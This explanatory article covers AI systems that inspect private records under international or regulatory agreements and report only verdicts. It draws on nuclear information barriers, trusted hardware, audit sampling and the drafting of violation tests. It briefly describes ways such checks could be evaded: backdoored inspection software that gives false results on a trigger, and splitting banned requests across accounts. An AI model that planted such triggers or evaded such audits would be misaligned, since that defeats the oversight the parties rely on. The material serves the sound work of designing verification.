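# AI inspector agents that report only violations of agreed rules

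## What an answer-only AI inspector is

An answer-only AI inspector is an AI system that reads private records or sensor data under an agreement between two parties and reports only whether one of them broke a listed rule. It is meant for cases where one side wants proof of compliance and the other will not open its files or buildings to provide it. Examples are rival states with an arms-control treaty and, with less at stake, a regulator and a company that guards its source code.

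The *inspected party* is the side whose facility or data the system examines, and the *inspecting party* is the side that wants assurance. Computer scientists usually call them the prover and the verifier. The *inspector model* is the AI model that reads the private material and decides whether it shows a violation. The *host* is whoever runs the computer that the model works on, which can be either party or an outsider both accept. Only the *verdict* leaves the computer, and it may be pass or fail, or one of true, false, unsure and error. The inspecting party never sees the records or the model's reasons.

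Before an inspection, the parties must agree on a written *violation test*, a criterion for cheating that is precise enough for software or a model to apply. Both sides then sign an *inspection plan* that fixes the inputs, prompts, code and permitted outputs. A plan for the regulator might specify one model, one question about how the company stores passwords, and two permitted answers.

### The nuclear precedent

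Arms-control engineers met this problem long before there were language models. A state that wants to show that a sealed container holds a real warhead can let an inspector measure the gamma rays coming off it, but the measurement can give away secrets of the warhead's design. The engineers' solution was the *information barrier*: equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a go or no-go result. (Chemical-weapons inspectors have something similar in analysers that check samples only against an approved database.)

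Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States built an early one around 1990, called CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology). *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a gamma-ray detector attached to a custom-built computer, which its designers kept very simple so that an outsider could check it. The computer had no operating system, and its entire memory consisted of four removable cards. One card held the agreed program. The inspecting side supplied another card with check codes for that program, and the processor compared the two word by word and stopped if it found a mismatch. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999) reports that CIVET verified warheads and warhead components in several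 American exercises and demonstrations.

A team of Russian experts later searched the design for ways to cheat, and many of their concerns also apply to AI. They warned of memory chips disguised as resistors, hidden transmitters, and altered software that would give a false result whenever the measured object carried a certain radioactive label. Machine-learning researchers would call the label a trigger and the altered software a *backdoor*, meaning hidden behaviour built into a model that appears only in response to a trigger known to whoever planted it.

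Sandia National Laboratories developed a second barrier, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), in fiscal years 2000 and 2001. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues explain in *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (2001) that the machine first records a template, a coarse gamma-ray profile in 17 energy bands, and later tests whether an item fits the template for its declared type. It measures the fit with a single number, a reduced chi-square, which shows how far the two profiles differ relative to the expected noise, and a value below 4 counts as a match.

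Two small computers share the welded steel case. The "red" one handles the classified spectrum, and the "black" one communicates with the operator. Once measuring begins, only whole-number codes pass between them. The black computer looks up each code in a list of fixed messages and shows the matching message on a four-line screen. On TRADS, a slightly older Sandia device, the screen showed yes, no or failure, according to *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007).

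Whoever supplies the machine could rig it. Seager and colleagues put protecting warhead secrets first and concluded that the inspected country must supply the machine. To reassure the inspector, they used a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anything in a file changes. The inspector types in a key, TRIS uses it to compute a hash of all its software, and the inspector compares the result with one from an identical machine whose software is known to be correct.

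### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) extended the problem beyond the nuclear setting. It defines a system as having *structured transparency* to the extent that the system enforces agreed standards about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. Secret ballots are an old example. Bomb-sniffing dogs are another, which Garfinkel, a co-author of the paper, had already used in a talk on surveillance (2018). In Garfinkel's example, a police officer opens a bag only if the dog barks. If the dog stays quiet, the officer learns only that the bag contains no bomb.

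Trask and colleagues also give two reasons why people so often end up choosing between secrecy and full access. One is that facts come bundled, so a driver's licence that proves its holder's age also shows everything else on the card. The other is that anyone who receives a copy of a record can do what they like with it. A trusted auditor who looks on everyone's behalf helps with both problems, but that auditor might misuse what they learn. If the auditor is an AI, the parties can at least try to erase its memory afterwards.

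The paper divides structured transparency into five components, and each of them puts a demand on an AI inspector.

| Component | What it demands of an AI inspector |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody else sees the records while the model processes them |
| Output privacy | The inspecting party cannot work back from the verdict to the records |
| Input verification | The records really come from the facility under inspection |
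| Output verification | The agreed model, with the agreed prompt, produced the verdict |
| Flow governance | Neither side can change the arrangement alone |

Privacy and verification conflict because the less the inspecting party sees, the less evidence it has for deciding whether to believe the verdict.

Drexler (2024), in *Security without Dystopia*, gave the AI a larger role. AI systems inside a security boundary would read raw data, follow any clue they find and report only specific threats through a filtered channel, while human investigators could ask a limited number of narrow questions. Drexler thought hostile states could use such arrangements too, since they have long benefited from selectively sharing information with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed to inspections of missile factories and to surveillance flights over their military sites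 with restricted cameras.

### What a language model adds

A TRIS unit can only check whether two gamma-ray profiles match. But many of the rules people want to enforce depend on questions of meaning, such as whether a company stored its customers' data carelessly or whether a text was part of a propaganda campaign.

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that a statement about secret data is true, which reveals nothing else about the data. But someone must first write the statement as a computation, in practice a circuit of arithmetic or logical steps, which limits what can be proved. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, calls this limitation a "semantic gap". A proof can establish that a particular calculation is right, and secure hardware can establish that a particular program ran, but neither helps much in checking whether code really implements the algorithm described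 in its accompanying paper.

A language model can take that question in plain words. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using one as the trusted third party that cryptographers normally try to do without. In this scheme, called a trusted capable model environment, the parties agree on a model, a prompt, limits on the inputs and a list of allowed outputs. In one example, which involves a regulator, the model reads a company's code and examines how the company uses its database. The prompt tells the model to answer YES only if the company stores private data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. The system allows only YES or NO as output.

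Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must keep no memory between runs, information must move only along paths that the parties have fixed and can check, and the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. In early 2025 they thought that engineers could meet each condition only in part. They also found no settled practice on who should host the model, and suggested a neutral organisation.

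A looser version of the idea is called an "LLM-secured system". In it, a large language model (LLM) permanently looks after someone's private data and decides which requests to grant and how much to reveal. This system is more flexible than an answer-only inspector, but it is much harder to limit what it discloses, because a free-text reply, unlike a YES, can contain any amount of secret material.

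The parties give up mathematical certainty. The privacy of a zero-knowledge proof rests on problems that mathematicians believe to be hard, whereas the reliability of a language model's answer rests on testing. Shumailov and colleagues accept that some of this weakness is permanent, because ordinary language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that the model computed exactly what the parties meant. Cryptographers could in principle run the model under encryption, which would at least protect the data mathematically. However, Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). They instead built a working version of the Shumailov scheme on secure hardware. Rowstron has built a prototype that gives one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error.

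Shumailov and colleagues ran one small experiment, in which they generated a thousand random graphs, networks of 5 to 25 points, and asked Gemini-1.5-Flash whether a proposed colouring with three colours was valid, meaning that no two linked points shared a colour. The model was right 35% of the time. When it approved a colouring it was usually correct (83%), but it approved only 14% of the valid ones. An inspector's *false-positive rate* is the share of compliant items that it wrongly flags, so this model's rate would have been 86%. Gemini-1.5-Flash is a 2024 model, and current ones are far stronger. The same model was more often correct when it wrote code to check a colouring, which suggests using ordinary software for rules that somebody can state exactly and the language model for the rest.

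### Two states and their data centres

Two rival states might sign an agreement about AI in which each declares an AI data centre and promises to run only models on a shared list, and never for uses on a second list of banned ones. Each state audits the other, so each is both an inspecting party and an inspected party. This arrangement follows Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper suggests banning uses such as covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unapproved users with work that could lead to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

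The two promises need different kinds of checking. Software can determine whether a model is on the list, since the answer is exact, but the inspector model must judge whether a permitted model helped to run a covert influence campaign. Cankaya regards the banned use of a permitted model as the hardest violation to catch.

The audits depend on records that nobody can change unnoticed. In Cankaya's design, devices on the data centre's network cables compute hashes of the traffic and send only those hashes to the inspecting party. The inspected party keeps the readable records. Each hash serves as a *commitment*, a fingerprint handed over in advance that makes any later change to the record detectable. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on audits of private models, states that a commitment must reveal nothing about the record and that its maker must be unable to produce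 a different record that fits it. At an audit, the inspecting party picks commitments at random, the inspected party produces the matching records, and the inspector model reads them in a sealed-off room inside the inspected party's facility.

The room needs a computer that both states accept. One candidate is a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. It can issue an *attestation*, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software it is running. In the procedure Duddu and He describe, the party that wants assurance sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs it together with a hash of the code, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one. The signing key is then the *root of trust*, which everyone must trust because nothing else checks it. Duddu and He assume that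 all parties trust the chip maker, such as Intel or Nvidia. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would, and prefers that each side bring its own computer and that a verdict be released only when the computers agree. Either way, the states will want to examine the inspector model, which favours an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and inspect.

Suppose the states may hold an audit every week, and each audit examines 3,000 randomly chosen workloads, where a workload is one request that a model has answered. If a share *p* of all workloads breaks the rules, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one workload in every thousand breaks the rules, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing a violation. The size of the data centre hardly affects this chance, which is why Cankaya thinks sampling can work. The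 formula assumes that the inspector recognises every violation in the sample. If it missed half of them, the chance of detecting at least one would fall to 78%.

Cankaya's reference fleet of 200,000 AI chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so a violation rate of one in a thousand means 17 million banned requests daily. A state that made only 10,000 banned requests a day would have about a 0.2% chance of being caught at each audit, and roughly a 9% chance over a year of weekly audits.

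## Deciding whether to use an AI inspector

Rivals often fail to agree on inspections because access that helps to check a rule also helps to spy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame this trade-off for the rarity of arms control, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) extends their argument to AI. A state must see enough to judge whether its adversary is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. A deal therefore needs a level of access that satisfies the inspecting state without exposing too much of the inspected one, and sometimes no such level exists. The two sides may then fail to reach an agreement even if both would prefer one to an arms race. For example, the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection, after talks stalled partly over how many inspections to allow.

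Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare every AI training run above a certain amount of computation. Operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed office would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Each extra piece of evidence might reveal valuable information, but withholding evidence leaves doubt that domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more.

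Better AI helps inspectors spot violations, but it also helps them work out other things from the same material. Suppose an inspecting party receives a year of power readings that confirm the size of a declared training run. A stronger model might later infer from those readings how the engineers organised the run, and nobody can take the readings back. An answer-only inspector avoids this problem because the inspecting party keeps only the verdict. But some doubt remains, and a bare "pass" gives a government little to show sceptics at home.

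Daley also warns that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If the leading state expects its lead to become permanent, it gains from surprise and has no reason to accept any monitoring. An AI inspector can help only where both sides want an agreement and secrecy is preventing one.

### Four ways to check a rule

| Option | What the inspecting party learns | What it can judge | Main costs | Readiness |
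|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human inspectors | Everything they see and remember | Almost any rule | Staff, and the secrets they carry home | Available now |
| Fixed sensors | A few agreed measurements | Physical quantities, such as power use or data traffic | Building and installing equipment that both sides trust | Simple devices exist, but versions fit for a treaty need development |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Only that a statement is true | Rules that somebody can write as a calculation | Heavy computing | Practical for small calculations |
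| AI inspectors | The verdict | Rules about meaning | Agreeing on a model, a test and a computer | Research prototypes |

Sensors and logs can do most of the checking for Daley's rule about training runs, because the rule depends on how much computing the chips did. A language model would add little. But no meter can detect a covert influence campaign, and nobody knows how to write a ban on such campaigns as a calculation, so checking that ban requires people, AI models, or both.

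*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the main reason for preferring a machine to a human inspector. People notice things around them and can recall them later, but programmers can write software that keeps and transmits only what the inspection requires, and both sides can read every byte of its code. An inspector model, however, differs from ordinary software because it has billions of parameters that nobody can read in the same way. Reading the code therefore gives assurance only about the software around the model, which can erase the model's memory and block every output except the verdict, and not about how well the model judges.

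Some of the technology already works. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have run a demonstration in which the parties could inspect the code and then run it on private data from several organisations. Harack thinks companies and oversight bodies could use this approach at scale today. It depends on hardware that supports secret computation. The main commercial version is *confidential computing*, which uses trusted execution environments. Harack considers it good enough for material of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models, but not for state secrets, because it was not designed to withstand attack by a great power. For state secrets, Harack suggests an extremely secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Baker (2025) likewise concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that research must make significant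 progress before states can confidently verify rules on large-scale AI.

### The case for sending people

Human inspectors need no such progress. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a full case for using them, which it calls "whole-lab inspection". It responds to people who think a slowdown agreed between the United States and China must wait for privacy-preserving tools that can survive attack by a hostile state, which might physically extract keys from chips or flip bits with a laser. Under whole-lab inspection, each country's inspectors would work inside the other's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read but not change company messages, work logs, code and records of computer use.

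Companies already collect much of this material. According to the commentary, most record employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of experiments. Inspectors could also question staff, examine hardware and ask what the largest computing jobs were for. They could then enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research autonomously, or a limit on how much a model may improve in the later stages of training. They might use AI agents to search the company's data for possible violations, which people would then review.

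The commentary's answer to the secrecy objection is that AI companies cannot keep their secrets from a determined state anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company chat. A foreign government can bribe or coerce insiders, hack the network or plant spyware in the hardware. Secret projects would also be hard to hide, because few firms make advanced chips. Auditors could compare those firms' production and sales records with the computing power each country declares, and check satellite images and electricity use.

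A state may still refuse an AI inspector. The argument about theft is strongest for an ordinary company's trade secrets, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will also use AI for sensitive work. Logs of that work could reveal their plans to an adversary. Even an adversary that can already steal some of the logs would gain from receiving all of them.

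If either country refused or later withdrew access, the commentary's fallback would be pressure, including export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. These measures might slow a rival, but they would not show whether it was following a rule.

The commentary cites as precedent the more than two decades in which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads by hand at each other's bases. But a warhead count reveals far less than a company's internal messages do. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, also expired in February 2026 with no successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

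Human inspectors and satellites may be enough for a very blunt agreement. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would let states switch them on again. That is a large part of the appeal for the two rival states, which want to keep their data centres running.

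### Who has inspected whom

Past agreements give some idea of which inspectors states will accept. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms-control agreements, dating from 1959 to 2015, in *Who Watches?*, which they wrote during a research sprint for Uppsala University in April 2026. The parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, but under only 53% of those in multilateral agreements. A body set up by the treaty carried out inspections under another 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and an outside body did so under the remaining 21%.

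Two states that gave the job to a separate inspector would therefore depart from almost all bilateral practice. Cankaya's proposal that each side bring its own computer is closer to what states are used to.

Separate bodies ran only 21% of all the mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which take place when one state accuses another of cheating. They also tended to get access to wider areas, while states that inspected each other looked more closely at particular items. Thirteen cases are not many, and the data cover only agreements that states signed, not arrangements they turned down. Still, the pattern is some reason to think that an accused state will more readily admit an inspector who does not work for its accuser. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee AI labs, while laying the groundwork for an international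 inspectorate.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed mainly to talk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes AI safety discussions as one of the most important results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. In September, when Xi Jinping visited the White House, the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

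Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan therefore treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Beforehand, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree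 on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", but that phrase is too vague for anyone to check compliance with it. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that Trump vowed during the same trip to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI.

Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 which kinds of AI agreement states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge about AI risks, if the sender can tolerate some misuse of that knowledge. They rated verification of rules for AI-enabled weapons "very limited" now and "limited" after five years, which is discouraging for the promise about military decisions. For rules about computations in data centres, like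 those of the two rival states, their answer was "no" now and "yes" after five years.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Human inspectors seem to belong under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof and sensors under infrastructure. An AI inspector does not fit neatly under any of them, because it does an overseer's job but needs trusted hardware and evidence that the agreed model ran. Shih and colleagues caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding ones acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

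### When an AI inspector is the better choice

An AI inspector has a clear advantage when there is too much unstructured material for people to read. Three people could read a weekly sample of 3,000 workloads from the data centre, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. But a sample of that size would almost always miss a state that makes 10,000 banned requests a day. Even an inspector that recognised every violation would need a sample of about 5 million for a 95% chance of catching the state. At two minutes each, 85 people would need a year to read one week's sample. A model could read it in time with enough chips, since the data centre itself answers 5 million requests in about half a minute.

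Checking the rule should also require interpreting meaning, as it does for the two states' ban on certain uses. Using a language model to check compliance with their list of permitted models would only add mistakes.

For now, AI inspectors are best suited to records that are sensitive but not state secrets, such as a company's valuable source code that a regulator needs to check. Where the inspected party has little to hide, human inspectors are usually better, because they can follow up a clue and explain what they found. Where the records contain state secrets, an AI inspector is much more attractive than a human one because it can forget what it read, but the secure hardware now on sale may not keep a rival state out.

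The parties must also be able to tolerate errors. If a model wrongly flagged one compliant workload in 100,000, a sample of 5 million would produce about 50 false alarms alongside about three real violations. That might be acceptable if an alarm only led to a request for closer access, as in Daley's scheme, but not if every alarm counted as a breach of the treaty.

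## Turning agreed rules into tests for a violation

The two rival states have promised to run only listed models in their data centres and never to use them for banned purposes. An inspector can't tell from either promise what to look for in a record, so someone has to turn both into what Shih and colleagues call "concrete, checkable claims".

The writer of the inspection plan first splits the agreement into single rules. A ban on "covert influence campaigns, fraud and weapons work" contains three, and each needs its own test because each kind of violation leaves different traces. The writer then separates the rules that can be checked by measurement or exact comparison from those that require interpreting a text. For every rule, the parties must define its terms, decide which records count as evidence, write the violation test, try it on cases both sides chose, and state when the inspector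 should answer "unsure".

### Limits that software can check

"Is this model on the list?" is a *bright-line* question, which means anyone who has the facts will give the same answer. Software can compute a hash of the model's parameters and look for it in the list. But the states must still define what counts as the same model. Engineers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, and the compressed copy has a different hash even though it behaves almost identically. Unless the states list each permitted version, an engineer who compresses a listed model will cause a violation.

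Limits on computing need more definitions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs above 10^22 FLOP, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach in about a week, would need advance approval. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, which includes further training of an existing model. Such further training has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

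Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and an operator might prefer whichever unit gives the lower total. The draft therefore requires both the number of operations in the format the chips used and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, and applies the higher figure. If two 8-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation, a run of 1.5 × 10^24 8-bit operations equals only 0.75 × 10^24 16-bit operations, but it still breaks the limit because the higher figure applies.

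Scher and colleagues point out that arms-control treaties often use numbers to prevent arguments about words. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, for instance, capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

Baker warns that proof of compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computing as a stand-in. As training methods improve, a developer could build a dangerous model with less computing and still pass every inspection.

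Other parts of the draft treaty set no numerical limit. It forbids activities that "materially advance" the world toward superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test whether an AI can do that. The draft therefore adds that unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Lawyers call this a presumption, and it makes violation tests easier to write because inspectors can rely on measurements instead of judging intentions.

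### Translating rules into code

A programmer can write an exact rule as software that both states can read and that gives the same answer every time. People have already done this by hand for some laws. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) mentions a project to encode the French tax code. It also found that OpenAI's o3 model solved the most tax cases when the model itself translated some of the statute into logic. A model that could do this translation reliably would save the states' lawyers and programmers a lot of work.

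Models can now easily turn laws into code that runs. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), GPT-4o translated 13 American state laws on data breaches into Python, and nearly all of the output compiled. But code that runs can still misstate the law. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model from January 2024 translated four sample statements, and three of the translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong. One measured distance with a function that ignores altitude, so it would put a satellite 400 kilometres overhead at a distance of zero. In a warm-up exercise, the model had called a function that did not exist, which was much less dangerous because the program failed.

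Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, ran a much larger test, giving GPT-5.1 the relevant legal text and asking it to recreate 95 decision models that experts had built by hand. The Dutch government uses these models on a website where people can check whether they need an environmental permit. For 58 of the models, Graus could run the official and generated versions on every combination of inputs, 13,080 in all. The two versions agreed in only 51–53% of cases on average, even though GPT-5.1 was told in advance which inputs to use and which outputs to produce.

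These figures probably understate what language models can do today, because Graus switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning and gave rare combinations of facts as much weight as common ones. When Graus counted only the best of five attempts, a third of the generated models matched the official ones completely. The experiment also showed that reading code is a poor way to check it. One generated model, for wind-turbine noise, scored 0.85 out of 1 for structural similarity to the official one but gave the same answer in only 30% of cases. Another was always right but scored only 0.37, because GPT-5.1 had removed steps that didn't affect the answer.

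Graus found that the generated models became 37–54% more similar to the official ones when GPT-5.1 received the inputs and outputs in advance. The states should therefore agree on the exact questions and permitted answers before a person or a machine writes the logic that connects them.

A new treaty has no official translation into logic to use as a benchmark. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, compared models' translations with each other instead. They asked nine leading models to turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions, joined by operators such as AND and OR. A *SAT solver*, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a formula, then found the combinations of facts for which two trees gave different results. Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common for a useful comparison, about half gave different results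 for at least one combination. One of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, turned some of these combinations into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

In one story, a company sells the police a system that infers people's race from biometric data. The EU AI Act bans such systems, with an exception for law enforcement. Four models' trees classified the system as illegal and four as legal, depending on whether the model read the exception as standing alone or as applying only to lawfully acquired data. Human experts also disagree, with civil-society groups reading the exception differently from the European Commission's guidelines. In another story, about a gym contract, one model mistakenly required both of two conditions when either was enough.

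Rival states could use this method before they sign an agreement. Each would write its own formal version of a rule, a solver would list the cases that the two versions decide differently, and the negotiators would settle those cases. The method cannot find an error that both sides make. In the gym story, two of the models shared a second mistake, which the comparison did not reveal.

### Words that leave cases open

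The question "Is this output part of a banned influence campaign?" is harder, because people who agree on all the facts may still answer it differently. *Closing the Loop* (2026) recounts the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's argument that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". A rule of "no vehicles in the park" clearly keeps out cars, but it does not settle whether someone may ride a bicycle there or put up an old tank as a war memorial. Legal theorists call this *open texture*, meaning that even carefully chosen general words leave unforeseen cases undecided.

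A good definition can reduce the number of doubtful cases. Many military lasers could blind a person, including those that only measure distance. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, bans only those "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their sole combat function or one of several. It covers both the naked eye and the eye with corrective lenses, which settles whether soldiers who wear glasses are protected. But an inspector must still judge what the designers intended.

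### Two drafts of a test for influence campaigns

Suppose the states' drafters begin with this test:

> Report a violation if the model's answer contains political material that aims to persuade people in another country and does not say who is behind it.

The test sounds reasonable, but it looks at a single answer, and a single answer rarely shows a campaign. A newspaper article that an ambassador will sign may have no name on it when the model writes it. People who run fake accounts, on the other hand, may first fill them with harmless chatter so that they look real. The drafters need evidence about what the customer was doing, and they might try again:

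> The inspector reports a violation if, within 30 days, one customer obtained at least 20 messages for publication, wanted them to hide their real source, and intended them for readers in another country, and if the messages or the online accounts that will carry them serve to influence an election or public policy there. It reports no violation if the customer's other requests show that the messages are for fiction, teaching or research and that nobody will present them as genuine. It reports "unsure" if the records leave any of these points open.

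| Case | What both states think | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks for angry posts by an invented foreign voter | No violation | Violation | No violation |
| An embassy asks for an article that its ambassador will sign | No violation | Violation | No violation |
| A university generates 500 fake posts to train a propaganda filter | No violation | Violation | No violation |
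| A contractor orders 300 posts about football by invented foreigners, for accounts that will later discuss an election | Violation | No violation | Violation |
| Exiles write 40 posts under false names for readers in their home country | They disagree | Violation | Violation |

The second draft gets the first four cases right, as long as the customer's other requests give enough context. The novelist's other requests might include chapters of the book. A note in the prompt saying "this is for a novel" should not be enough, since anyone can add one.

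This context makes inspections more expensive. The audit picks individual workloads at random, so the plan must require the inspected party to give the inspector model the same customer's other records for the month. Reading those records for every workload in a sample of 5 million would be a huge amount of work. A quick first screen could choose which workloads need the extra reading, but it must let more through than the first draft, which would throw out the football posts.

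The exiles are a harder problem because their home government may call the posts a covert campaign, while the state that hosts them may see free speech by people who would be in danger under their own names. The governments have to decide what they want to ban before better wording can settle this. They could exempt private groups that no government pays or directs, but the inspector would then need evidence about who pays or directs each group.

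Each state should contribute test cases, including some that it wants the rule to allow, and write down its own answers before it sees the model's. The parties should also set some cases aside while they draft, because otherwise the wording may fit the cases they discussed and fail on new ones.

The two governments also need to agree on what "unsure" means. An inspector may be unsure because a record is missing, which the inspected party can supply, or because the rule does not settle the case, which only the two governments can clarify. Separate answers for the two cases would be more useful than a single "unsure", though they would reveal slightly more. A software failure should count as an error, as it does in Rowstron's prototype.

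If an "unsure" result has no consequences, a cheating state has a reason to keep vague records, but counting it as a violation would penalize an honest state for the treaty's bad drafting. A sensible compromise is to give the inspected party a deadline for producing missing records and to send unclear cases to a joint committee.

### How often models and lawyers agree

The best evidence on compliance judgements comes from *AIReg-Bench*, by Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025). They used a language model to write 120 pieces of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, such as software for credit scoring or exam proctoring. Three people from a group of six with legal training scored each document from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with a particular article of the EU AI Act. Ten language models then did the same task.

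Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human experts. It scored within one point of their median on 113 of the 120 documents, and its agreement with the median was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.651 on a similar scale. For example, they gave one credit-scoring document scores of 1, 5 and 5. The two agreement figures are not directly comparable, because a median evens out differences between individual judges. Two experts, one strict and one lenient, also caused much of the disagreement, and without them the experts' figure rises to 0.786.

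These results are encouraging for AI inspectors, but less so than they look. An inspector has to give a verdict, and a one-point difference could turn a pass into a fail. The experts also chose the middle score 65 times out of 360, so an inspector that copied them would often have to return "unsure". Some models were far too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored documents above the human median 54% of the time and below it less than 2% of the time. When Marino and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its scores became less lenient but matched the experts' scores less closely overall.

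*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) examines how much the wording of a rule matters. Five open-weight models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 principles that the AI company Anthropic had written for its Claude models. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. One of the principles they disagreed on most was a requirement to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". It is hard to tell whether a reply about fixing a spreadsheet meets that requirement. A violation test should therefore specify what to answer when a rule is irrelevant to the record.

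He and colleagues then had a model redraft five especially contentious principles. To measure disagreement, they gave a single judge model twelve instructions for reading a rule, based on principles that American courts use. They calculated the entropy of its answers, which is 0 if all twelve readings give the same answer and 1 if they split evenly. Redrafting reduced the average entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10 on 5,000 conversations not used in the redrafting.

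Some of this consistency came from weaker requirements. The original version of one principle required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the new version required it not to "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a reply about cooking satisfies the new version and arguably fails the old one. Negotiators who use a model to edit a treaty should check whether it has changed a duty to act into a duty to refrain.

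### Narrow rules or broad judgement

The states can respond to open texture by writing narrower rules or by trusting the inspector's judgement. With a narrow rule, each state knows in advance what it may do, and software can often check compliance. But it is easy to follow the wording of a narrow rule while defeating its purpose. Under the second draft, for example, a campaign could avoid a violation by ordering 19 posts a month through each of many customer accounts.

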